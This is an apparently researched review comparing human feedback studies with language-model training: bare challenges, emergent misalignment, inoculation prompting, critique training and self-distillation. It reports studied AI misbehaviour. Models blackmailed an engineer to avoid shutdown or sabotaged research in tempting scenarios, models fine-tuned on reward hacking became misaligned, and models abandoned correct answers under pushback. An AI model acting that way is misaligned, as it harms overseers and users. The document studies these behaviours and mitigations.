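The same empty challenge can therefore help a model that has room to rework the problem, which is hard to reconcile with any account in which the challenge itself causes the harm. A reply limit restricts the model's working space, which is perhaps the closest thing a model has to limited attention. But the experimenter imposed that limit, and nothing in Lee's results indicates that thoughts about the self had used up the space.

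Lee's results also show that an apology is weak evidence that a model has changed its answer. OLMo-2 7B, one of the four models, opened 80% of its longer replies with a concession such as "You're right" or "I apologize", yet it abandoned only about 20% of its correct answers.

*Not One Belief* (2026), by contrast, reports that empty challenges lead models to abandon correct answers but not to correct wrong ones. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, both models abandoned over 40% of their right answers under pushback and corrected no more than 14% of their wrong ones. Small size can't fully explain these results, since Lee's models were also small. The questions, the forms of pushback and the space allowed for a reply could all contribute.

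*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes cases where a reasoning model's written working stayed correct under repeated pushback while its final answer changed to a wrong one. The paper traces the failure to the point where the model writes its answer. This is evidence against the theory that self-concern distracts the model from the task, which predicts that the working should get worse under pressure. But most of the evidence comes from Qwen3 models, and another language model judged whether the working was correct, so every such change may not happen this way.

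A proper test of self focus would keep the correction fixed and change only the remark about the model. One prompt would read "Step 3 is wrong", another "Step 3 is wrong, and you are bad at algebra", and a third "Step 3 is wrong, but you are brilliant at algebra". Laban and colleagues, Saadat and Nemzer, Lee, and Tang and Lin instead varied the wording of the doubt, its source or the space for a reply. Their studies show that models can react badly to disagreement with no content, but they don't test whether the human finding about praise also applies to models.

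### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Some developers worry that correcting one behaviour will teach a model something about its whole character. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, gives an example of this worry. If training taught Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that did not serve the person, the model might generalise to being an entity that "cares more about covering myself than meeting the needs of the person".

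Clear rules make behaviour more predictable, violations easier to spot and manipulation harder, and Askell and colleagues favour them where mistakes would be very serious. Elsewhere they prefer judgement and a few well-understood rules. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that the previous constitution was a list of standalone principles, and that the company changed its approach because it came to believe that models need to understand why it wants certain behaviour.

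The constitution presents the example as a risk and reports no experiment on it. The closest experimental evidence concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly on unrelated tasks. Betley and colleagues demonstrated it in 2025 by further training models on code with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models went on to give toxic responses to ordinary prompts unrelated to code. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and training on insecure code framed as educational did not either. The second result suggests that the code's apparent purpose mattered as well as its flaws.

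The experiment only partly matches the constitution's worry, because imitating flawed code is not corrective feedback. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a closer match, emergent misalignment in a model that had learned reward hacking. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), ordinary alignment training then made the model behave safely in chat-like conversations but left it misaligned on agentic tasks, where a model takes actions. Training on documents that cut the association between reward hacking and bad behaviour removed the broader misalignment.

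All these results involve training towards bad behaviour. They do not show that a well-meant but overly narrow rule, such as always recommending a therapist, would do comparable harm.

A popular explanation for why fine-tuning on a narrow lesson changes a model broadly is that models learn many kinds of character from the text they first train on, and fine-tuning strengthens an unpleasant one. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four open models before and after such fine-tuning and found stronger internal features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation afterwards. Artificially strengthening single features made well-behaved models give misaligned responses up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features in misaligned models returned them close to normal. When the researchers searched a million web documents for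 the likely origin of these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Removing such a feature also reduces misalignment, but only partly. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) studied a model that gave misaligned responses about 21% of the time after being trained on bad medical advice. Deleting the model's persona direction, a pattern of internal activity associated with the bad character, cut the rate to about 10%, while deleting a random direction left it near 22%.

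Fine-tuning may do more than strengthen a villainous character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that it also damages the model's ability to keep characters apart and play them consistently. As evidence, the paper reports that answers become less stable when the model repeatedly responds to the same question in the same role.

### Does the model have to think about itself?

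The constitution's example is a sentence beginning "I am", which could suggest that all this is self focus. There is some evidence for a connection with the self. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) trained three models to recognise their own writing, which reduced emergent misalignment whether the training came before or after the harmful fine-tuning. Corrupting that ability made the misalignment worse. The harmful fine-tuning itself reduced self-recognition to about chance.

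However, a model's description of itself does not always match its behavior. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) fine-tuned one model, Qwen 2.5 32B, on six different datasets. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned. Others produced harmful answers at high rates but described themselves as aligned and rejected their own harmful outputs when shown them. This second group is evidence against the idea that models misbehave because they have a poor opinion of themselves.

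A shared feature is enough to explain the spread. Suppose the same internal feature makes both flawed code and a villain's dialogue more likely. An update that strengthens this feature to make the code more likely also makes villainous answers more likely elsewhere, without the model having to assess what sort of entity it is.

The harm also affects different tasks. A self-conscious typist gets worse at typing, the task the feedback was about, whereas a model fine-tuned on insecure code gets better at producing insecure code, as its training rewards, and worse on other tasks.

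Inoculation prompting offers a further test, because it leaves the training examples alone and changes how the prompt frames them. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers trained models on insecure code under an instruction that began "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When tested without that instruction, the models showed no broad misalignment, but they had still learned it. Prompting them with "You are evil" brought it back fairly easily, and even "You write secure code" brought some of it out.

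The size of the update explains this more simply than an interpretation based on self-image, in which the model has no reason to think badly of itself because it was only following orders. When a model learns to imitate a token, the push on that token's score (the number the model converts into a probability) is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability it already gives the token. Suppose a flawed line begins with a token that has a probability of 0.05 under a neutral prompt and 0.60 under the evil one. The push is then proportional to 0.95 in the first case and 0.40 in the second. Because the evil instruction already makes the token more likely, training puts less pressure on the model to change its default behaviour.

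This account implies that an inoculation prompt should work better the more strongly it brings out the unwanted trait before training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites earlier work that found this correlation and reports that its own prompts often failed to bring out the trait at all. After trying ten rephrasings, the researchers settled on asking the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

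The method also works on traits unrelated to good or bad character. Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) used training that favoured playful, brief answers. A model asked for brevity during training became almost as playful as one trained ordinarily, but showed almost none of the brevity once the request was removed. It is hard to see how the length of a model's answers could involve its self-esteem. In some of the paper's other tests, the technique reduced a trait below its starting level, so it isn't precise.

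### What is left of self focus

There is no good reason to expect the 1996 pattern in reward updates. Developers don't need to worry that praise will weaken a reward or that a harsh judge will discourage the policy.

For feedback in context, only the advice to keep feedback on the task still holds. A bare challenge such as "Are you sure?" can make a model less accurate than it was in its first answers, which is absolute harm, and the risk grows as the model gets more of those answers right. But this challenge is about as unspecific as a correction can be, since it names no step and gives no reason. Its failures therefore support giving more specific feedback, because "in step 3 you subtracted 10" at least gives the model a claim it can check.

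Kluger and DeNisi's broader point, that feedback can change more than the behaviour it addresses, also holds for models, though through shared features rather than divided attention. Narrow training targets carry this risk, and a developer who tests only the corrected behaviour will miss the other changes. For example, a chatbot trained always to recommend a therapist could score better and better on emotional conversations while becoming more self-protective about tax questions, which the developer would discover only by testing it on tax questions.

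## Corrections in words: answers, hints and explanations

A correction that includes the right answer gives the learner something to check her work against, which a bare challenge does not. In Kluger and DeNisi's 1996 data, the average $d$ was 0.43 when the feedback supplied the correct solution and 0.25 when it did not, which suggests that including the answer helps. If effects vary as widely in both groups as they do overall, about 33% would be negative with the solution and about 40% without it, so supplying the answer makes harm only a little rarer.

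Kluger and DeNisi explain the benefit by arguing that a learner who keeps getting something wrong usually has a mistaken hypothesis about how the task works, and that feedback teaches her something only if it lets her reject that hypothesis. The learner in the earlier example turned 2x − 10 = 8 into 2x = 8 − 10 and got x = −1. If a teacher says only "wrong", she may suspect that she expanded the bracket badly and change 5x − 10 to 5x − 2. Her usual method then gives x = 3, and she can't tell whether that is right either. If she knows that the answer is 9, she can see that this change doesn't work and try another. If the teacher explained the sign error, she wouldn't have to search for the mistake.

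On this view, extra words help only when they rule out something the learner still believes. Explaining a rule she already follows wastes her time, and doing the step for her may leave her mistaken idea uncorrected.

### Verdicts, answers and explanations

Research on computer-based teaching offers the cleanest comparisons, because a program can give every learner in a group the same kind of message. The meta-analysis *Effects of feedback in a computer-based learning environment on students’ learning outcomes* (2015) pooled 70 effects from 40 studies of feedback on individual questions.

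| Feedback | In the algebra example | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | "Wrong." | 0.05 |
| Correct answer | "The answer is x = 9." | 0.32 |
| Elaborated, for instance with an explanation | "Add 10 to both sides, to cancel the −10." | 0.49 |

People learned almost nothing from being told only whether their answer was right or wrong. Giving them the correct answer provided most of the benefit of an explanation. Explanations were especially helpful for higher-order outcomes, which require learners to do more than recall what they saw. Individual effects ranged from −0.78 to 2.29, so some were negative even though the averages don't show it.

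A later analysis reached a similar ranking with more data. *Effects of computer-based feedback on lower- and higher-order learning outcomes* (Mertens, Finn and Lindner, 2022) used 163 effects from 77 experiments in a network meta-analysis, which combines direct comparisons with indirect ones. If explanations beat answers by 0.2 in some experiments, and answers beat no feedback by 0.3 in others, the method can estimate that explanations beat no feedback by 0.5, even if no experiment compared the two. Elaborated feedback was the most likely to rank first, both for recalling material and for applying it to new problems. Simple verdicts, the least informative kind of feedback, did worse than the other kinds.

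"Elaborated" feedback can be either a hint or a full explanation. *Elaborated feedback and learning* compared the two by randomly assigning 107 undergraduates to four conditions. Students received either the key formula as a cue or a concise set of problem-solving steps, and they answered either multiple-choice questions or questions that required them to produce their own answers. When students had to produce answers, the steps led to better performance on new problems (transfer). The steps also reduced the mental effort students spent on things other than learning, whereas overload from the extra text would have been expected to increase it. With only about 27 students per condition, though, the experiment is too small to establish how much explanation is too much.

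### The crutch

Kluger and DeNisi nevertheless worried that a learner may use feedback to get each answer right without learning to do the task herself. Her scores would then rise during practice, and the weakness would appear only later, on a task without the same help.

One of their examples comes from computer instruction. In *Prompting, feedback and error correction in the design of a scenario machine*, Carroll and Kay (1988) built four training versions of a commercial word processor. Each allowed only one path through a procedure, but they differed in how they prompted users, gave feedback and dealt with errors. Overall, people who trained on these versions got started better than people who learned on the real program, but those who trained with prompts and feedback did relatively badly on transfer tasks. Carroll and Kay suggested that so much information had obscured how the steps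 fitted together.

Their result is a shortfall relative to training with less explicit direction. Help itself wasn't obviously the problem, because training was particularly efficient with the version that combined prompts with automatic correction. That version fixed mistakes without making users read about them. (Efficient training is not the same as good transfer, so this comparison is only suggestive.)

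Goodman, Wood and Hendrickx (2004) found a similar drawback to specific feedback in an experiment reported in *Feedback specificity, exploration, and learning*. More specific feedback improved performance during practice, but people who received it explored less. Their advantage did not last when time passed or the task changed, so practice scores alone would have overstated the benefit. Goodman and colleagues concluded that people who got more and less specific feedback may have learned in different but equally beneficial ways, so the result does not prove that specific feedback harms learning.

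A companion paper, *Feedback specificity learning opportunities and learning* (2004), found that more specific feedback helped people learn how to respond when performance was good but hindered them from learning how to respond when it was poor. For example, a trainee pilot whose instructor mentions every small drift off course seldom drifts far, so she gets plenty of practice at flying straight and little at recovering. In later work, Goodman, Wood and Chen found that people with less specific feedback did encounter more of the challenging parts of their task and relied more on explicit, deliberate processing.

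These experiments compare levels of specificity with each other, so they show only that more specific feedback sometimes did worse than less specific feedback. The crutch argument plausibly explains why practice scores mislead, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold explanations, because Mertens and colleagues found that elaborated feedback was likely to be best for both recall and transfer.

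### Children who already knew the method

Experiments on children's mathematics provide stronger evidence of absolute harm. In *The Effects of Feedback During Exploratory Mathematics Problem Solving*, second- and third-grade children solved 12 unfamiliar problems about mathematical equivalence, such as finding the number that completes 3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + □. After each problem they received no feedback, feedback on their answer, or feedback on their strategy, and all later had a short lesson. Feedback improved the procedural knowledge of children who had known little at the start, but those who had known more did better without it.

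Children who know more may also differ in other ways, such as confidence or how much help they get at home. In *Feedback Both Helps and Hinders Learning*, Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson (2015) therefore tested whether prior knowledge itself changes the effect of feedback. In the experiments, which also appear in Fyfe's dissertation, *Is that correct?*, she taught a correct strategy to only some of the children. Feedback helped the children she had not taught and harmed those she had.

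In three further experiments, Fyfe taught every child a strategy, then assigned them at random to no feedback, the correct answer after each problem, or the correct answers at the end. Feedback was harmful in one-to-one tutoring and in a classroom, but it helped when a computer presented it without the experimenter.

The comparison groups received no feedback, so the negative results count as absolute harm in the sense psychologists use. The feedback in these three experiments consisted only of correct answers, so the results are not evidence against long explanations. The children's prior knowledge can't fully explain why feedback was harmful, because the children in the computer experiment had been taught too, and feedback helped them. Fyfe's results suggest that attention to the self played a part, which would fit the 1996 finding that feedback worked better when it came from a computer.

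### Models reading a correction

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) measured how much written feedback in a model's context adds to a request for a better answer. The researchers corrupted responses to 500 hard prompts in four ways, which gave 2,000 flawed responses, and also used 1,000 more natural examples. A large and a small model then tried to improve the responses, with and without feedback about the problem. The table shows how often the revision solved the problem.

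| Model and examples | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, corrupted responses | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Small model, corrupted responses | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Large model, natural examples | 70% | 89% |
| Small model, natural examples | 26% | 53% |

Both models had a second try in both conditions, so the gains come from the feedback and not from trying again. The small model gained most, as Fyfe's untaught children did. The results otherwise differ from Fyfe's, because the large model still benefited, even though it had less room to improve. The score covers only the problem that the feedback described, so a revision could fix that problem, damage another part of the response and still count as a success.

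More detailed feedback also beats a verdict in context. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, gave models up to ten further chances at questions they had got wrong, with one of three kinds of feedback:

- "The answer is wrong!"
- A critique that the model wrote itself, with access to the correct answer and, where available, a full solution.
- A critique from GPT-4.1 mini, with access to the same material.

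The critiques were supposed to identify the faulty step and explain how to reach the answer without revealing it, and a filter masked the final answer if a critique included it. With GPT-4.1 mini's critiques, Llama 4 Maverick eventually solved 73.3% of the problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, which was 26.7 percentage points more than with the verdict alone. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it reached 96.5%, 10.6 points more than with the verdict alone.

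The gains on AIME look larger than they are because the 2024 competition had only 30 problems. Maverick's gain of 26.7 points amounts to eight problems. Llama 4 Scout gained 33.3 points and the older Llama 3.3 gained 26.7, a difference of two problems. That is weak evidence for Jiang and colleagues' suggestion that newer models may be more receptive to good feedback. The critiques both pointed to a step and explained it, so the experiment can't separate the value of localisation from that of elaboration.

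Jiang and colleagues estimated the accuracy of an ideal model that fully incorporated the feedback, and were surprised by how far real models fell short of it. Even the best models stayed 15–25% below that level on AIME. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model could find the answer by its fourth attempt if it ruled out the ones it had tried, but the models often kept returning to one or two wrong choices. Raising the randomness of their answers barely helped. Discarding answers they had already tried helped more, but did not close the gap.

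Jiang and colleagues classified the problems that remained unsolved on four of the test sets for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. In 63% to 100% of these, the feedback was clear and accurate but the model failed to use it. Bad feedback accounted for roughly 30% on MMLU Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The researchers also checked whether the model's confidence, its familiarity with the subject or the number of reasoning steps explained the failures, and found that none did.

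All of this could only be shortfall, because the models retried only the questions they had got wrong and kept every right answer, so accuracy could not fall. A person who doesn't know which answers are right can't limit retries in this way. In the studies of bare challenges, most of the damage came from models abandoning right answers, which this design prevents.

### Explanations of somebody else's mistakes

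A developer can also put examples of mistakes in a prompt before asking a new question. In *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) tested how much explanation such examples need. They gave seven models, including Llama 3 70B and several versions of Cohere's Command R, prompts with eight worked mathematics problems. The "plain" prompt showed each question with a correct solution. A second version added a wrong solution to each, and a third also included GPT-4's explanation of what was wrong and how to fix it.

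The averages below, calculated from the scores in the paper, are for solving new problems across four mathematics datasets.

| Model | Correct solutions only | Wrong and correct solutions | Wrong and correct, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 70.6% | 72.3% | 71.9% |
| Command R | 44.0% | 41.1% | 39.3% |
| Command R+ | 51.8% | 55.5% | 52.3% |
| Command R Refresh | 57.3% | 59.2% | 56.7% |
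| Command R+ Refresh | 60.4% | 63.6% | 60.5% |
| Titan Text G1 Express | 26.1% | 28.6% | 27.7% |
| WizardLM | 75.4% | 76.3% | 75.4% |

Every model did worse on average when the examples included explanations than when the same examples left them out. Most of the differences are small, and Alazraki and colleagues put the overall difference at 1.9 points. But across all their tasks, which included judging solutions and correcting faulty ones, models did better without explanations in 88% of comparisons. They did better without them by an average of 2.2 points even when correcting faulty solutions, where a written account of a mistake ought to be most useful.

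These losses are a shortfall relative to the shorter examples. The plain prompt is closer to a control group without feedback, since it contains no mistakes or corrections. Compared with that prompt, most models given explanations solved new problems about as well or slightly better. Command R was the exception, with a drop of 4.7 points, which is absolute harm. But it also dropped 2.9 points when it saw the wrong solutions without explanations, so much of the harm came from showing it mistakes at all.

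Length doesn't explain why the examples with only wrong and correct solutions did so well. Alazraki and colleagues lengthened the plain prompt from eight problems to fourteen, which made it about as long as the prompt with wrong and correct solutions, and the plain prompt still did worse in over 80% of comparisons. The models seem to have worked out the explanations for themselves. Human raters scored 300 of the models' critiques on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 1.01 when the prompt contained sample explanations, 0.98 when it contained only wrong and correct solutions, and 0.68 when it contained only correct ones.

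Alazraki and colleagues conclude that the explanations are redundant and may impose unnecessary constraints. Their models date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than current ones, so the effect sizes are out of date. The conclusion is also limited to explanations of other solvers' mistakes on other problems. When Jiang and colleagues gave models critiques of the models' own attempts at the current problem, the extra detail clearly helped.

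### Training on critiques

Written corrections can also be used as training data. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce correct answers. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) instead trained models to reproduce GPT-4o's critique of a response, given the question and the possibly faulty response. At test time, the models only had to solve problems.

Models trained this way beat models trained on the less detailed task of imitating correct answers by 4–10% across six mathematics benchmarks. The advantage held for three families of base model, Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math and DeepSeek-Math. The method also matched SimpleRL, a reinforcement learning system that used 140 times as much computing power.

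Here the model learns to give corrections but never receives any on its own work. A student who marked a thousand algebra papers would probably get better at algebra too, but we would learn little from that about how she responds to corrections to her own work.

*Critique-GRPO* (2025) comes closer to correcting the model itself. It extends GRPO by adding written critiques to the numerical reward. The model samples answers, and a rule or another model critiques them. The model then revises its answers with the critiques in context, and training uses both the critiques and the scores. A critique can be a statement that the solution is incorrect, the same statement with the right answer added (7/25, in the paper's example), or a step-by-step analysis.

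Adding the right answer to the verdict made almost no difference to how well a version of Qwen2.5-7B already trained with reinforcement learning revised its work. The step-by-step analysis helped much more. People in the computer-teaching experiments, by contrast, got most of the benefit from the answer alone. However, the comparison between critiques measured how well the model used a critique in its context, not which critique produces a better model after training.

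Both methods run the written correction through the model before an optimiser changes any parameters, either as text to produce or as advice for a revision. In self-distillation, the student's input never includes the correction.

### Giving reasons for good conduct

Extra words help most in alignment training, where developers try to make a model behave well. Anthropic had found that models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional scenarios designed to tempt them, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 not to do this. They measured how often it acted harmfully in scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

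| Additional training | Rate of misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 transcripts of an assistant not taking the bait | 15% |
| Similar transcripts, with more reasoning about ethics and values | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the same material | about 1% |
| A much smaller set of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

To get the transcripts with reasons, the researchers added instructions to the prompt while a model generated the responses, then removed those instructions before training. They kept only responses in which the assistant resisted the temptation. The assistant therefore acted the same way in both sets, but it was more likely to discuss why this mattered in the set with reasons. Repeating some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set gave similar results, so the number of examples doesn't account for the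 difference.

The bare demonstrations removed about a third of the bad behaviour, while the transcripts with reasons removed more than four fifths. The bare demonstrations were therefore much less effective, but they did not increase misalignment.

Kluger and DeNisi's point about hypotheses may explain why explanations mattered so much here when they were redundant in Alazraki and colleagues' mathematics prompts. A wrong solution beside a correct one usually shows where they differ, and a capable model can infer the rule. But a transcript in which an assistant doesn't blackmail anyone is compatible with many rules. The assistant may have thought blackmail was wrong, or it may have ignored the opportunity and carried on with its work. Kutasov and colleagues report that the assistant tended to do the latter in the weaker responses. Giving a reason excludes some of the rules that would fail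 in a new situation. This is only a conjecture, since one experiment put mathematics in a prompt and the other trained ethics into the weights.

More words were not enough by themselves, either. In the last stage of producing the advice data, Claude reread the relevant part of its constitution and rewrote the response to fit it better. Without that rewrite, the misalignment rate was 19%, barely below where it started, although the unrevised responses were already advice about difficult situations, written under instructions to follow the constitution. The quality of the reasoning evidently mattered a great deal, so "demonstrations versus reasons" is too simple a description of what the researchers changed.

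The model trained on the advice data also did better on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. That data contained only about 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million for the largest set of temptation scenarios, and the user faced the dilemma instead of the model. Training directly on scenarios like those in the blackmail tests reduced misbehaviour in those tests without a matching improvement elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

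Kutasov and colleagues also tried teaching the principles without demonstrating them in conversation. They trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems, then on generic chat transcripts. With a large, carefully constructed set of documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Their overall impression is that teaching principles and demonstrating good behaviour work best together.

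## Training a model to match a copy that has seen the solution

A written correction can also be used to train a model that isn't shown it. In self-distillation, one copy of the model, the student, answers a problem. Another copy, the teacher, is also given privileged information, such as a worked solution, and predicts each token of the student's answer. Training averages the gap between the two copies' predictions over every position in the answer and adjusts the student's parameters to shrink that average. It treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed, because otherwise the gap could also shrink if the teacher learned to ignore the correction.

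Researchers call this method on-policy because it trains the student at positions in the student's own answers. A student that imitates reference solutions practises only how to continue correct work, whereas this method also gives the student targets after its own mistakes.

Zhao and colleagues, who call their version On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), minimise this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{n=1}^{|y|} D\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x, s, y_{<n})\,\|\,p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n})\big)\right]$$

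Here $x$ is the problem, $s$ is the reference solution, $y$ is the student's answer and $y_{<n}$ is the part of that answer before position $n$. Unlike the student's probabilities $p_S$, the teacher's probabilities $p_T$ depend on $s$. $D$ measures how far $p_T$ is from $p_S$, usually as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which sums $p_T \log(p_T/p_S)$ over all possible tokens.

In the earlier algebra example, the student gave a minus sign after "2x = 8" a probability of 0.6, and the teacher gave it 0.1. If a plus sign is the only alternative, the divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.4) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.6), or about 0.55. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a critical review of the method, Robert and Qader (2026) calculate that the push on each token's score is proportional to the gap between the two probabilities, so it is zero where the copies agree. Here the gap is 0.5 for both signs, so training pushes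 the plus sign's score up and the minus sign's score down with equal strength.

The two copies can diverge sharply even where there is no mathematical mistake. Zhao and colleagues found that the copies' predictions differed far more on a few stylistic tokens than on mathematically meaningful ones, so style dominated the training signal. They now cap how much each possible token can add to the loss.

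### Gains in science, code and mathematics

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) introduced a closely related method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). Its teacher reads whatever feedback the task provides, such as a program's error message. If another of the model's attempts at the same problem succeeded, the teacher reads that attempt instead. In one example, the model wrote a function that returned all the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The teacher's predictions then differed from the student's at only a few tokens, around the mistake. An error message can also provide targets when every attempt fails, whereas GRPO learns nothing in that case.

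Hübotter and colleagues compared SDPO with an improved version of GRPO on science questions and tool use. After up to five hours of training, SDPO averaged 70.2% across two models and five tasks, and GRPO averaged 66.6%. Both methods beat the untrained models on every task. Most of SDPO's lead came from one model's chemistry results, where Olmo3-7B-Instruct rose from 22.8% to 56.7% with GRPO and to 80.0% with SDPO. Across the other nine combinations of model and task, SDPO's lead averaged about one point, and GRPO scored higher in three of them.

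SDPO also did better than GRPO on competitive programming problems, where the teacher read error messages. It reached 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many sampled answers.

In mathematics, Zhao and colleagues matched or beat GRPO while generating far less text. Their method samples one answer of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while Robert and Qader say GRPO usually samples eight answers of up to 16,000 tokens each. They report that OPSD raised Qwen3-1.7B from 36.7% to 43.9% on AIME 2025 at its best checkpoint (a saved version of the model), but the score fell to 41.1% by the end of training. They warn that repeating a test as short as AIME with different random sampling can change a score by up to fifteen points.

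### Fewer words of doubt

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that SDPO made several models worse at mathematics. They traced the problem to how reading a solution affects a model. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which reasons at length before answering, four levels of help on 100 problems that it solved between an eighth and half of the time. They then counted its uses of ten words that often express uncertainty, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

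| What the model saw besides the problem | Correct | Tokens per answer | Uncertainty words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without the reasoning that led to it | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer it had written earlier with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution, including the reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Much of the drop in uncertainty words comes from shorter answers, but the words also became less frequent, falling from about 14 per thousand tokens to about 5.

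A model that can see the solution can safely answer without hesitation. To test what happens when a model without the solution learns to write this way, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on two sets of 800 correct answers. The model had written one set unaided and the other with the full solution in view.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | After training on unaided answers | After training on solution-guided answers |
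|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.79% | 51.04% | 20.21% |
| AIME 2025 | 37.92% | 40.00% | 12.71% |
| AMC 2023 | 89.06% | 87.66% | 57.03% |
| MATH500 | 92.19% | 90.93% | 65.52% |

The training made the model worse in absolute terms, and the drop is far too large and consistent to be sampling noise. Errors in the training answers can't explain it, because their final results were all correct. Length might, since the guided answers averaged about 2,000 tokens and the unaided ones about 12,000. A model that learns to stop early has less room to find and fix mistakes, whatever words it uses.

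The first test, which had the model imitate finished answers, made it worse, and so did SDPO, which trains on the student's own attempts. When the teacher saw the full solution, the student's score fell by about 40% on AIME 2024 and about 15% on AMC 2023, while GRPO slightly improved both scores. Hiding the reasoning part of the solution from the teacher reduced the drop, but the student still scored below its starting point.

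Kim and colleagues also tested the uncertainty words directly by training the model with GRPO while giving all ten words an advantage of −0.5 or lower, even in correct answers. As with SDPO, scores fell and answers became shorter, though scores fell less. This is good evidence that discouraging the words does harm. But "wait" often introduces a check, so a model that stops writing the word may also stop checking. The experiment can't separate the effect of expressing doubt from the effect of the work that follows it.

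These words may not be the whole explanation. In experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) found that the teacher discouraged similar words whether training helped or harmed the student (*What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*). Weakening the training signal at those words also barely changed how often the student wrote them.

A model's average score can rise even as the range of problems it can solve shrinks. Robert and Qader describe an experiment by Nicolicioiu and colleagues in which self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on a single attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%, but lowered the share of problems it could solve in at least one of 16 attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%. Whether the training made the model worse depends on how many attempts its users can make at each problem.

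### Why chemistry improved

Hübotter and colleagues also saw shorter answers, up to 11 times shorter than GRPO's, but scores went up. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to task coverage, the range of problems the model has to handle.

The chemistry set has 2,400 questions but only six main types, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights, and its test questions are new examples of those types. The programming test used the same 131 problems for training and evaluation, with some of the test cases hidden during training. A model can safely stop hesitating when it is repeatedly given problems it has practised. In contrast, Kim and colleagues trained their model on about 14,000 varied mathematics problems and tested it on competitions that were not in the training data.

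To check this explanation, they trained Qwen3-8B on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 mathematics problems. With 128 or fewer, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training problems and shortened the answers by a factor of up to eight. With 512, the shorter answers began to hurt its performance relative to GRPO. A narrow enough set of mathematics problems therefore reproduces the chemistry result, which suggests that the result wasn't due to chemistry itself.

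On competition problems the model had not trained on, SDPO did the most harm when the training set was smallest, and even with the full set the model scored lower than it had before training. More variety in the training problems therefore reduced this harm, although it made SDPO's task harder during training. A developer who tested only on familiar types of problem would see the fast improvement and miss the harm.

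### Fixed and moving teachers

Zhao and colleagues keep the teacher's parameters fixed at their initial values. Hübotter and colleagues let the teacher follow the student slowly, and found that training was more stable than when the teacher changed at the student's pace. In the setting Kim and colleagues took from SDPO, each update replaces the teacher's parameters with 95% of their old value plus 5% of the student's, so the original parameters make up less than half of the teacher after 14 updates.

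In mathematics, Kim and colleagues found that even a teacher that moved this slowly did more damage than a fixed one. They describe a feedback loop in which the student learns to write more confidently, the teacher picks up some of that confidence, and the teacher's next targets are more confident still. Their main experiments used a fixed teacher, so the 40% drop occurred without the loop.

A fixed teacher doesn't benefit from anything the student learns. Robert and Qader discuss a compromise that updates the teacher only after the student's reward has clearly improved. They note that the systematic comparison of rules for updating the teacher used no privileged information, so nobody yet knows which rule is best for a teacher that reads solutions.

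### Better teachers, worse students

In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether the best privileged information to give a teacher is the kind that helps it solve the most problems. They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 725 competition problems, and counted a problem as solved if at least one of eight attempts was right. They then trained a student with each kind of teacher and tested each student, without help, on AIME 2025.

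| Privileged information | Problems the teacher solved | Student's score on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | 66% (no training) |
| Full solution | 95.9% | 56% |
| Plan of the solution | 99.4% | 56% |
| List of subproblems | 99.2% | 63% |

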